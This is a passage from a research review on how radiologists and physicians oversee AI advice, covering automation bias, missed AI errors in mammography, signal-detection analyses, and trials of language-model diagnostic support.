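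Jiang and colleagues do not make clear whether the models read the earlier mammograms or the later ones, on which radiologists did find the cancer. If the models read the later ones, we cannot conclude from the 83% that AI would have found the missed cancers sooner.

Little research addresses this question. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, found only seven suitable studies of AI errors in breast screening, covering 447,676 examinations. Most counted missed cancers and false alarms without describing what they looked like. One exception was a Swedish study of 9,581 women, in which the AI gave low scores to seven cancers. Six of them appeared as masses with spikes radiating from the edge, a classic sign of breast cancer, which suggests that AI does not miss only small, faint cancers.

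### Which AI mistakes second readers correct

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied what people do when they review an AI's marks on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader, either one of five radiologists or the commercial AI Breast-SlimView, marked suspicious spots. Four other radiologists were the second readers for all 220 women. They could accept, dismiss or add marks, and their decision was final. This gave 1,760 double readings, counting each breast separately.

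The researchers decided at random whether the AI or a radiologist read first, and whether the second reader knew which had read first. All marks appeared as the same plain boxes. They set the AI's threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the average radiologist, but at that threshold it raised many more false alarms.

| First reader | Measure | First reading alone | After second reading |
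|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| AI | Specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | Sensitivity | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Radiologist | Specificity | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The final decision was right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% of the time when a radiologist did. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the gap to the AI's false alarms. When they compared readings in which the first reader had been equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading, so second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong AI reading than a wrong human one.

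This advantage came mainly from removing false alarms. After an AI reading, the second reading raised specificity by eight points but sensitivity by less than two. After a radiologist's reading, it raised sensitivity by more than six points. The comparison is rough because the AI's own sensitivity has a margin of error of nearly eight points. Still, it suggests that second readers were good at removing the AI's false alarms but did little to make up for its misses. Across both kinds of first reader, second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed.

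Second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers, most of them small masses or subtle differences between the breasts, but dismissed no correct marks by radiologists. Greater suspicion of the AI may therefore have led them to dismiss some real cancers as well as false alarms. Knowing who had read first raised the share of readings in which the second reader corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages are of all readings, many of which contained no error to correct, so they are not catch rates.

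Second readers removed some types of false AI marks more often than others. They removed 63% of false marks on macrocalcifications (29 of 46), which are coarse calcium deposits and usually harmless. They removed 46% of those on microcalcifications (81 of 177), which are finer specks that sometimes indicate early cancer, and 21% of those on benign masses (9 of 42), which can look much like tumours.

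These rates fit the idea that people catch errors that look wrong to them and miss plausible ones. But second readers may also have had good reason to trust marks on masses, because 92 of the AI's 121 marks on masses were on cancers. Only 16 of its 121 marks on microcalcifications were on cancers, and none of its 33 marks on macrocalcifications were. Readers who dismissed more of the marks on masses would have avoided some false alarms but probably also missed cancers.

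The study also cannot show that the pattern is specific to AI, because Sossavi and colleagues sorted only the AI's marks by type. Second readers might have let through a colleague's false marks on masses just as often as the AI's. A better test would use mistakes that a person would hardly ever make. The AI did make some of these, including 23 false marks on tissue where two radiologists later found nothing abnormal, but 23 marks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

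The AI's errors may have been easier to catch in this study than they would be in practice. The second readers had seen a summary of the AI's common failures beforehand, and because its specificity was 71.5%, they had plenty of practice at dismissing false marks. A more accurate AI might make fewer obvious errors. All the women came from one centre, cancer was far more common than in screening, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. One of the study's authors works for Hera-MI, which makes the software, although the lower final accuracy does not favour the company's product.

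### Plain and plausible mistakes by general models

General AI models make some mistakes that look absurd once someone notices them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of questions that people find easy, Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. An AI model sorted the errors by cause, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. People needed about a minute for a typical visual question, so checking an answer takes little time.

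The overseer still has to look at the picture, because in 40% of the failures the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A written count of five mugs looks as plausible as a count of four, so these errors are easy to see only for someone who does the task again.

Checking a sample of similar questions would not help much either. Kelly and colleagues wrote four closely related versions of each question. When one of the 12 best models failed on any of the four, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. Hedging may not be a reliable warning. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%, but the researchers did not count how often the models hedged when they were right.

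Written explanations can make an error harder to notice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes measuring how often a medical model describes what an image shows but gives the same answer when the image changes. A clinician could easily take such a description as evidence that the model had used the image to reach its answer.

Long arguments are even harder to check, because there may be no picture to compare them with. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to difficult physics questions from three leading models of the time. The final answer was wrong in 83 of them. In another 24, the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, much like the model that correctly reports a collapsed lung because it detects a drain.

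Even careful readers struggled to locate such errors. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step went wrong first. An overseer may therefore correctly sense that an argument is flawed but be unable to show others where.

Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight AI models to check the solutions. Giving these checkers the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong. It did not clearly help when the final answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. The researchers then told seven of the checkers that the wrong final answers were correct. The share of these solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, although the reasoning was the same. Nobody has run this test on human overseers,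 who may be less easily swayed.

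## Reading medical images with wrong or missing AI flags

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists a test much like the one that swayed those AI checkers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system, but the researchers had chosen every suggestion in advance. The suggestion for each mammogram was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The rating guides what doctors do next but is not a diagnosis.

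The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, caught over twice as many mistakes as the inexperienced radiologists but still missed more than half. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists followed it more than the other two groups.

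The third column implies that all three groups changed nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions to wrong ones. If these rates apply to the 40 test mammograms, where 30% of the suggestions were wrong, then the ratings after review were wrong about 38% of the time in the inexperienced group, 36% in the moderately experienced group and 29% in the very experienced group. The first two groups therefore did worse than the unreviewed suggestions.

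The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so these numbers do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Some of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped readers who would otherwise have chosen another category. The scoring was also strict, since even a neighbouring category counted as an error. Sánchez adds that the simulated system erred far more often than real ones do and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Still, other researchers have found the same tendency. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

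### Wrong advice from a human expert

Radiologists may follow wrong advice just as readily when they think it comes from a colleague rather than an AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. About half were radiologists. The others worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor received six right suggestions and two wrong ones, and the wrong ones came with plausible supporting findings.

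Human experts prepared all of the advice, but some doctors read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing on a par with experts. Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other doctors about 38 points more often. The stated source made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

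Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no better at resisting it. Apparent automation bias in an experiment may therefore be partly an ordinary tendency to go along with advice. But Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, while software can show them an answer before they have formed their own.

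Each radiologist saw only two wrong suggestions. About 28% rejected both and about 28% rejected neither. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each suggestion, we would expect 25% in each group, so the split doesn't show that there are two kinds of reader. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would follow wrong advice. A hospital could not use a test this short to pick out its best overseers.

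Wrong advice was also especially harmful when the abnormality was in a part of the X-ray that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A doctor who didn't know to check those places had no evidence against the advice.

### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

A wrong suggestion at least gives the reader a claim to examine. The Nottingham mammography experiment mentioned earlier (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*) tested what happens when the AI fails to flag a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with AI six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes.

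The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the AI. A typical reader therefore found only five or six of these cancers instead of 10. The second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' study did about as badly on cancers that a first reader had missed.

False flags seemed to do no harm. The test set included 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, and readers' median specificity on them rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. One reason may be that the software showed a score beside each mark, and readers took a low score as a sign that a spot which had worried them was probably harmless. AuntMinnie reproduces a normal mammogram on which the AI made three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it.

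*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) concludes that readers were reasonably good at judging when to doubt a flag. That seems too generous, because they still recalled about 61% of these healthy women. The cases were hard even without AI, since the readers had recalled about 79% of them when working alone.

A general reluctance to recall anyone could also explain why, in the second round, readers recalled fewer of the women with missed cancers and fewer of the healthy women with false flags. Every reader worked alone first and with AI second, so the experiment cannot rule out that familiarity with the task contributed. But general reluctance probably does not explain everything, because recalls fell by 32 percentage points for the missed cancers and by only 18 for the false flags.

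### What the eye tracking shows

On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall quotes the researchers' interpretation that readers searched less hard when the AI had not highlighted the right area, and so overlooked cancers.

The data show more clearly that readers put in less effort than that this made them miss cancers. In a 30-second reading, they made about 13 fixations instead of 14. One fewer fixation is unlikely to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they would otherwise have found, unless that fixation would have landed on the cancer. Readers may also have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. An average over the whole reading cannot distinguish between these possibilities, which call for different remedies. Requiring readers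 to search the entire image would help those who never looked at the cancer, but not those who looked and dismissed it.

The readers' fixations were also slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Taib and colleagues report this for the healthy cases with false flags, but AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. Shorter fixations in the healthy cases would fit readers looking more quickly at marks they did not believe. When the AI was right, its suggestions did not measurably change how readers looked at the image.

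A narrower search is not always a worse one. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without AI. With AI, the share of the breast within a small angle of the radiologists' fixations fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, while time spent on the area of the cancer rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time hardly changed.

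These radiologists did better with the AI, which raised their AUC from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers had not filled the test set with the AI's mistakes, so its marks presumably drew attention to the right place most of the time. When the marks are right, looking less at the rest of the breast does little harm. It hurt the Nottingham readers' performance because the AI had missed more than a third of the cancers in their test set. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Gommers's team warned that guided attention could lead to automation bias.

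### When sensitivity falls but ability does not

Radiologists can find fewer cancers with AI even as they get better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The study of cancer prevalence by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues shows how. Three Swedish radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two of them read each case, and if either flagged it, two discussed it. Six weeks later they repeated the process with an AI made by Lunit, the company whose software the Nottingham team also used.

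With the AI, the radiologists found 284 of the 379 cancers instead of 307. They also wrongly recalled 53 of the 379 healthy women instead of 124. Applying the signal detection formulas to these counts, and to the original screening decisions years earlier, gives the following results:

| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
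| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |

The AI raised the radiologists' *d′* from about 1.3 to 1.8, so they distinguished cancers from healthy cases better. The criterion also rose, so they needed more evidence before recalling a woman. If *d′* had improved while the criterion stayed at −0.2, sensitivity would have risen to about 86% and specificity to about 75%. If *d′* had not improved and the criterion had risen enough to give the 86% specificity they reached with the AI, sensitivity would have dropped to about 60%. The radiologists missed more cancers because they became more reluctant to recall women, but the better information made up for much of that loss.

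Their changes of mind fit this account. After seeing the AI's output, the first reader switched from flagging a case to clearing it 66 times and made the opposite switch twice. The second reader did so 102 times and four times, respectively. In 57 of these 168 switches from flagging to clearing, the woman had cancer. Nearly all of the switches were in cases the reader had put in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion, and readers were more likely to dismiss subtle signs than obvious ones. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23.

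Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two things that people call automation bias. In one, readers shift toward the AI's balance between missed cancers and false alarms, so they make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. In the other, readers accept wrong output and make more errors of any kind. A hospital might be able to correct the first by setting the AI to flag more cases. The Nottingham team likewise recommended setting thresholds to reduce missed cancers, but warned against adding marks. Their readers took a median of 25 seconds over a case with no marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more.

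The original screening radiologists had a higher *d′* than the study radiologists, but they also knew about any symptoms and past biopsies, so the comparison is not a fair test of skill. The AI's score of 2.2 is more informative because the AI worked from the same images as the study radiologists. The AI alone separated the two groups of women better than the study radiologists did with its help.

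### Radiologists who make too little use of a good AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist estimated the probability of various abnormalities, sometimes with an AI's estimate, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and sometimes with both or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to the history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

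The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved their accuracy by about 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when its estimate was in the uncertain middle range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been highly confident that nothing was there.

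To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined two pieces of evidence. The model uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

final log odds = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (radiologist's own log odds)

Here *d* is a weight, unrelated to *d′*. The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the AI's output if the abnormality is present to its probability if the abnormality is absent. A radiologist who used both sources perfectly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to their own information. The best-fitting model had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

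Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI gives an output that is 10 times as likely when the abnormality is present as when it is absent. If the radiologist's information and the AI's output are independent, the radiologist's estimate should rise to 71%. With the weights from the experiment, it rises only to about 35%.

In this model, giving the AI's estimate too little weight would waste good advice, but it could not make a radiologist do worse than with no AI. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the estimate as independent evidence even though the AI and the radiologist had examined the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow and correctly judge it harmless. The same shadow might be the main reason the AI estimates a 30% chance of an abnormality that only 10% of patients have. The radiologist becomes more worried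 because 30% is well above 10%, even though they have already taken the shadow into account and the AI's estimate may add nothing. It may even be reassuring, if the AI usually gives higher estimates for shadows that turn out to matter.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that treating the evidence as independent would push the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, the AI made radiologists less accurate, as predicted. They concluded that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. The calculation covers one abnormality at a time and assumes that radiologists would not change their behaviour if they knew how the hospital had sorted the cases.

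This finding seems to conflict with Dratsch's, in which radiologists gave a purported AI too much weight. The set-ups may partly explain the difference. Dratsch's readers saw a definite category after 10 correct suggestions in a row, while Agarwal's saw a probability and knew that the AI lacked the patient's history. But people can also give the same system too much weight in some cases and too little in others. If radiologists give every output about the same weight, they will give too little to a strong, correct one and too much to one that adds nothing. Telling them to trust the AI more, or less, would reduce one mistake and increase the other.

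### Why screening can improve anyway

Reader studies suggest that people are bad at finding what an AI misses. But in the largest trial of AI in breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial described earlier, AI support raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% without lowering specificity.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial's main question, whether AI support would increase interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases compared with 93. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI support, just within the 20% increase the researchers had set in advance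 as their limit. AI support therefore did not increase interval cancers beyond that limit, but the trial did not establish that it reduced them.

The rise in sensitivity came partly from finding more cancers at screening, which raises sensitivity even if interval cancers stay the same. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. With 6.4 found at screening and the control group's 1.76 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been about 78%, so the extra cancers account for about two-thirds of the improvement. Many of these may be cancers that AI support caught early, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

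All of this is consistent with the Nottingham result, because an AI can help readers with the cancers it marks and harm them on the ones it misses. The overall effect depends on how many cancers fall into each group. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that a commercial AI gave its highest score to 1,002 of 1,254 cancers, or 80%. As a rough guide, suppose an AI marks 80 of every 100 cancers and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the other 20, as they did in Nottingham. They would miss about six cancers they would have found alone. To offset this, they would have to find six or seven more of the 80 marked cancers, an improvement of eight percentage points.

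A gain of that size is plausible, because an AI can detect many cancers that people miss. For 40% of the interval cancers in the Norwegian data, the AI had given its highest score to a screening that the radiologists had passed as normal. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's AI on 115,973 NHS mammograms, with more than three years of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and it detected a quarter of the interval cancers. A high score does not guarantee that a radiologist shown the AI's mark would have recalled the woman, but such marks could help radiologists find more cancers.

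The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the Nottingham test set. If readers lost the same 32 points on those 14, they would have needed to gain about 17 points on the other 26 to break even. The same software could therefore worsen readers' performance in a laboratory test and still improve it in a clinic.

MASAI also used the AI's score to decide how many radiologists read each examination. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with a score from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were the most likely to show cancer. Sánchez reports that reading workload fell by 44%. The trial compared this whole arrangement with two human readers, so we cannot tell from its results how well a radiologist corrected the AI. A cancer diagnosed from symptoms before the next screening round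 would count as an interval cancer whether the AI and the radiologist had both missed it or nobody could have seen it at screening.

A week after the Nottingham results appeared, the same journal published a prospective study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that their rate with AI was similar to that of breast specialists. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, compares the two studies and argues that the human reader accounts for the difference. Readers surely matter, but the mix of cases could produce opposite results even if every reader behaved the same way.

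### What enriched test sets exaggerate

The most obvious distortion is the number of AI errors. The Nottingham set contained 20 cases that the AI had treated as negative, and 14 of them were cancers. Someone who knew this would have treated a clear AI result as a warning, although in screening it usually means that there is no cancer. If about eight women in 1,000 have cancer, as in MASAI, and the AI gives a low score to a fifth of those cancers, fewer than two of every 1,000 women screened have a cancer that it scored low. Readers who relaxed when they saw no mark were following a habit that would usually serve them well at work but led to errors on this test set.

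Filling a test set with cancers also changes how people read. Without AI, the radiologists in the prevalence study wrongly recalled 33% of the healthy women, while the original screening radiologists had recalled fewer than 2% of the same women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that their radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and became readier to recall. The AI therefore had many false alarms to remove, and specificity rose by 19 points. A radiologist who already clears 98% of healthy women could gain at most 2 points. The loss of sensitivity might also be smaller in practice, because screening radiologists already use a threshold for recall close to the AI's.

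These studies could also overstate how well readers would catch the AI's misses in practice. Readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare, and sorting women by AI score makes it even rarer in the low-score group, where the AI's misses are. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists who read low-risk lists to become less willing to recall women. If so, radiologists in a clinic could catch an even smaller share of the cancers the AI missed than the Nottingham readers did, though there would be far fewer such cancers to catch.

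Experience with the software could have a similar effect. The Nottingham readers knew mammography well but had little practice with AI, and nobody has repeated the experiment with readers who have watched the same system perform well for years. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable AI might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. A newer version of the AI used in MASAI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found, up from 87.1% for the older version. A radiologist reading one case at a time would have little chance of noticing a drop of the same size.

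## Diagnosing patients with wrong advice from language models

A language model reads a patient's history and test results and writes a conclusion, such as "most likely a blood clot in the lung", instead of marking an image. The conclusion is harder to check than a mark because the physician has to consider which other diseases could explain the same findings.

The few available timings fit this. In the Nottingham mammography experiment, each mark seemed to add only about two seconds to a reading. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) timed physicians as they diagnosed written cases. Physicians with only their usual reference sources took a median of 565 seconds per case. Those who could also ask the model GPT-4 took 519 seconds, about 8% less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody timed the checking separately, and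 both groups had to write out their reasoning, but physicians who just copied the model's answers would presumably have finished much sooner.

Some written conclusions are easy to check. Electrocardiogram machines have long printed a diagnosis beside the trace of the heartbeat, and a physician can check a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, by looking at the spacing of the beats. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong printed diagnosis of this rhythm in a quarter of cases. They rejected the rest, a better catch rate than even the most experienced radiologists achieved in Dratsch's mammogram experiment. Even so, 10% of the cases ended in unnecessary drug treatment.

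Language models also write fluently, and a confident paragraph may be more persuasive than a box on an image. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Planted errors and trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each one.

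Half of the physicians were offered the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors, the errors were clinically significant and about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next tests.

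| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because the second group was given them in only half of its cases. If those physicians did as well as the first group on the other three cases, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with wrong recommendations. The rate was probably even lower among physicians who read the wrong recommendations, since some never opened them.

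Time pressure may have contributed. The physicians had 12.5 minutes per case, and physicians in Goh's study took more than nine minutes to diagnose a similar case without a model. At that speed, a physician who formed an opinion first would have had about three minutes left to read the recommendation and investigate any disagreement.

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so we cannot tell from the trial whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done much worse with the same flawed advice, or just as well. The result does show that physicians were still vulnerable to flawed advice after 20 hours of training, which included practice in criticising a model's answers.

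The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines two effects. Wrong advice may have led some physicians away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone, while others may only have missed the help of correct advice. The second effect could be large. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, describes another trial by the team, in which 58 physicians with the same amount of training scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. If physicians without ChatGPT had scored as low in the first trial, even the group given three flawed recommendations would have outscored them. This is only a possibility, because the two trials may have differed in their cases and scoring.

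GPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than usual here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but physicians' chances of catching the remaining ones would depend on how plausible they looked.

### Good advice that made little difference

Goh's trial is the best-known example of the opposite problem. At the end of 2023, the researchers recruited 50 American physicians and gave half of them access to GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases, based on real patients whose records had never been published. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

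The trial does not establish that the physicians received good advice, though many readers conclude that they rejected it. GPT-4's answers scored 92% when the researchers used instructions they had refined over several rounds. The physicians had no training in writing such instructions, and nine of the 25 with access had used ChatGPT once at most. They typed their own questions and may have got worse answers. Goh and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they did not test it by showing physicians the answers that had scored 92%.

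The scoring may also have favoured the model. Physicians earned points for listing findings that supported or opposed each of three diagnoses, as well as for the final diagnosis. A busy physician might leave out evidence that seemed obvious, while a model can easily write out the full list. On the final diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, but the confidence interval was 0.7 to 2.8, so the trial was too small to show whether the model helped. The model's score was also imprecise, because it came from only three attempts at each of the six cases.

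A third possibility is that physicians saw the right diagnosis on the screen and did not believe it. Agarwal's radiologists similarly gave too little weight to an AI's estimates, but they all saw the estimates. Physicians in Goh's trial may not have seen the right diagnosis if they asked the model poor questions, so nobody can distinguish disbelief from poor questions without examining what the model told each physician.

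Later trials have generally been more favourable. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 92 physicians worked on five complex cases that required decisions about tests and treatment, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that assistance from a language model improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions. An improvement of this size would move an average physician from the 50th percentile of unaided colleagues to about the 58th.

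The benefit also depends on what the model shows. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, a standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, though neither gain was statistically significant. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found a larger gain, but its 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again with a model on the same day, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the cases twice.

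Evidence from ordinary care is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that the physicians were not simply copying, but the notes would look equally similar if they had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show how many of its mistakes they noticed.

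### Wrong labels that survived contrary evidence

Physicians who cannot check each piece of advice might still learn that a system is unreliable from its results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people who reported being physicians. The fictional system produced labels instead of prose, but a label, like a language model's diagnosis, is a conclusion about the whole patient.

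Participants saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug was useless.

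At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First (105 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
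| Second (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second (118 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The ratings hardly differed between the experiments, although the drug worked in one and had no effect in the other. In both, participants rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients with the "high sensitivity" label.

In the first experiment, the participants' own choices made the AI's labels look correct. The average participant treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would recover. The difference arose because the participant had treated more of the first group, but someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the AI had been right. A fair test required comparing treated with untreated patients under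 each label, and the average participant left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

Participants had less of an excuse in the second experiment. The average participant treated 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. About eight of the treated patients and about 13 of the untreated ones would have recovered, roughly the same proportion. Participants still rated the drug's effectiveness for these patients at 47. Those who gave the drug more often tended to rate it as more effective, perhaps because they remembered the treated patients who got better.

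The labels explain the 20-point difference, but the whole overestimate can't be attributed to them because the experiments had no group of patients without labels. The effect may not depend on AI, since Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among internet volunteers in an earlier study that did not emphasise AI. They also acknowledge that it can be reasonable to defer to a classification when the disease is unfamiliar, and the physicians had no reason to think this one was unvalidated. That would justify following the labels at first, but it is a weaker justification for the final ratings, where the physicians were asked what the drug had done.

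The participants received feedback seconds after every decision and still did not reliably discover that the system was faulty. In a hospital, results may arrive weeks later or not at all, and other treatments and illnesses make them harder to interpret. Physicians therefore seem unlikely to reliably discover a faulty system from their own patients' outcomes, although they could also use their medical knowledge, which was useless for the invented disease.

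### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

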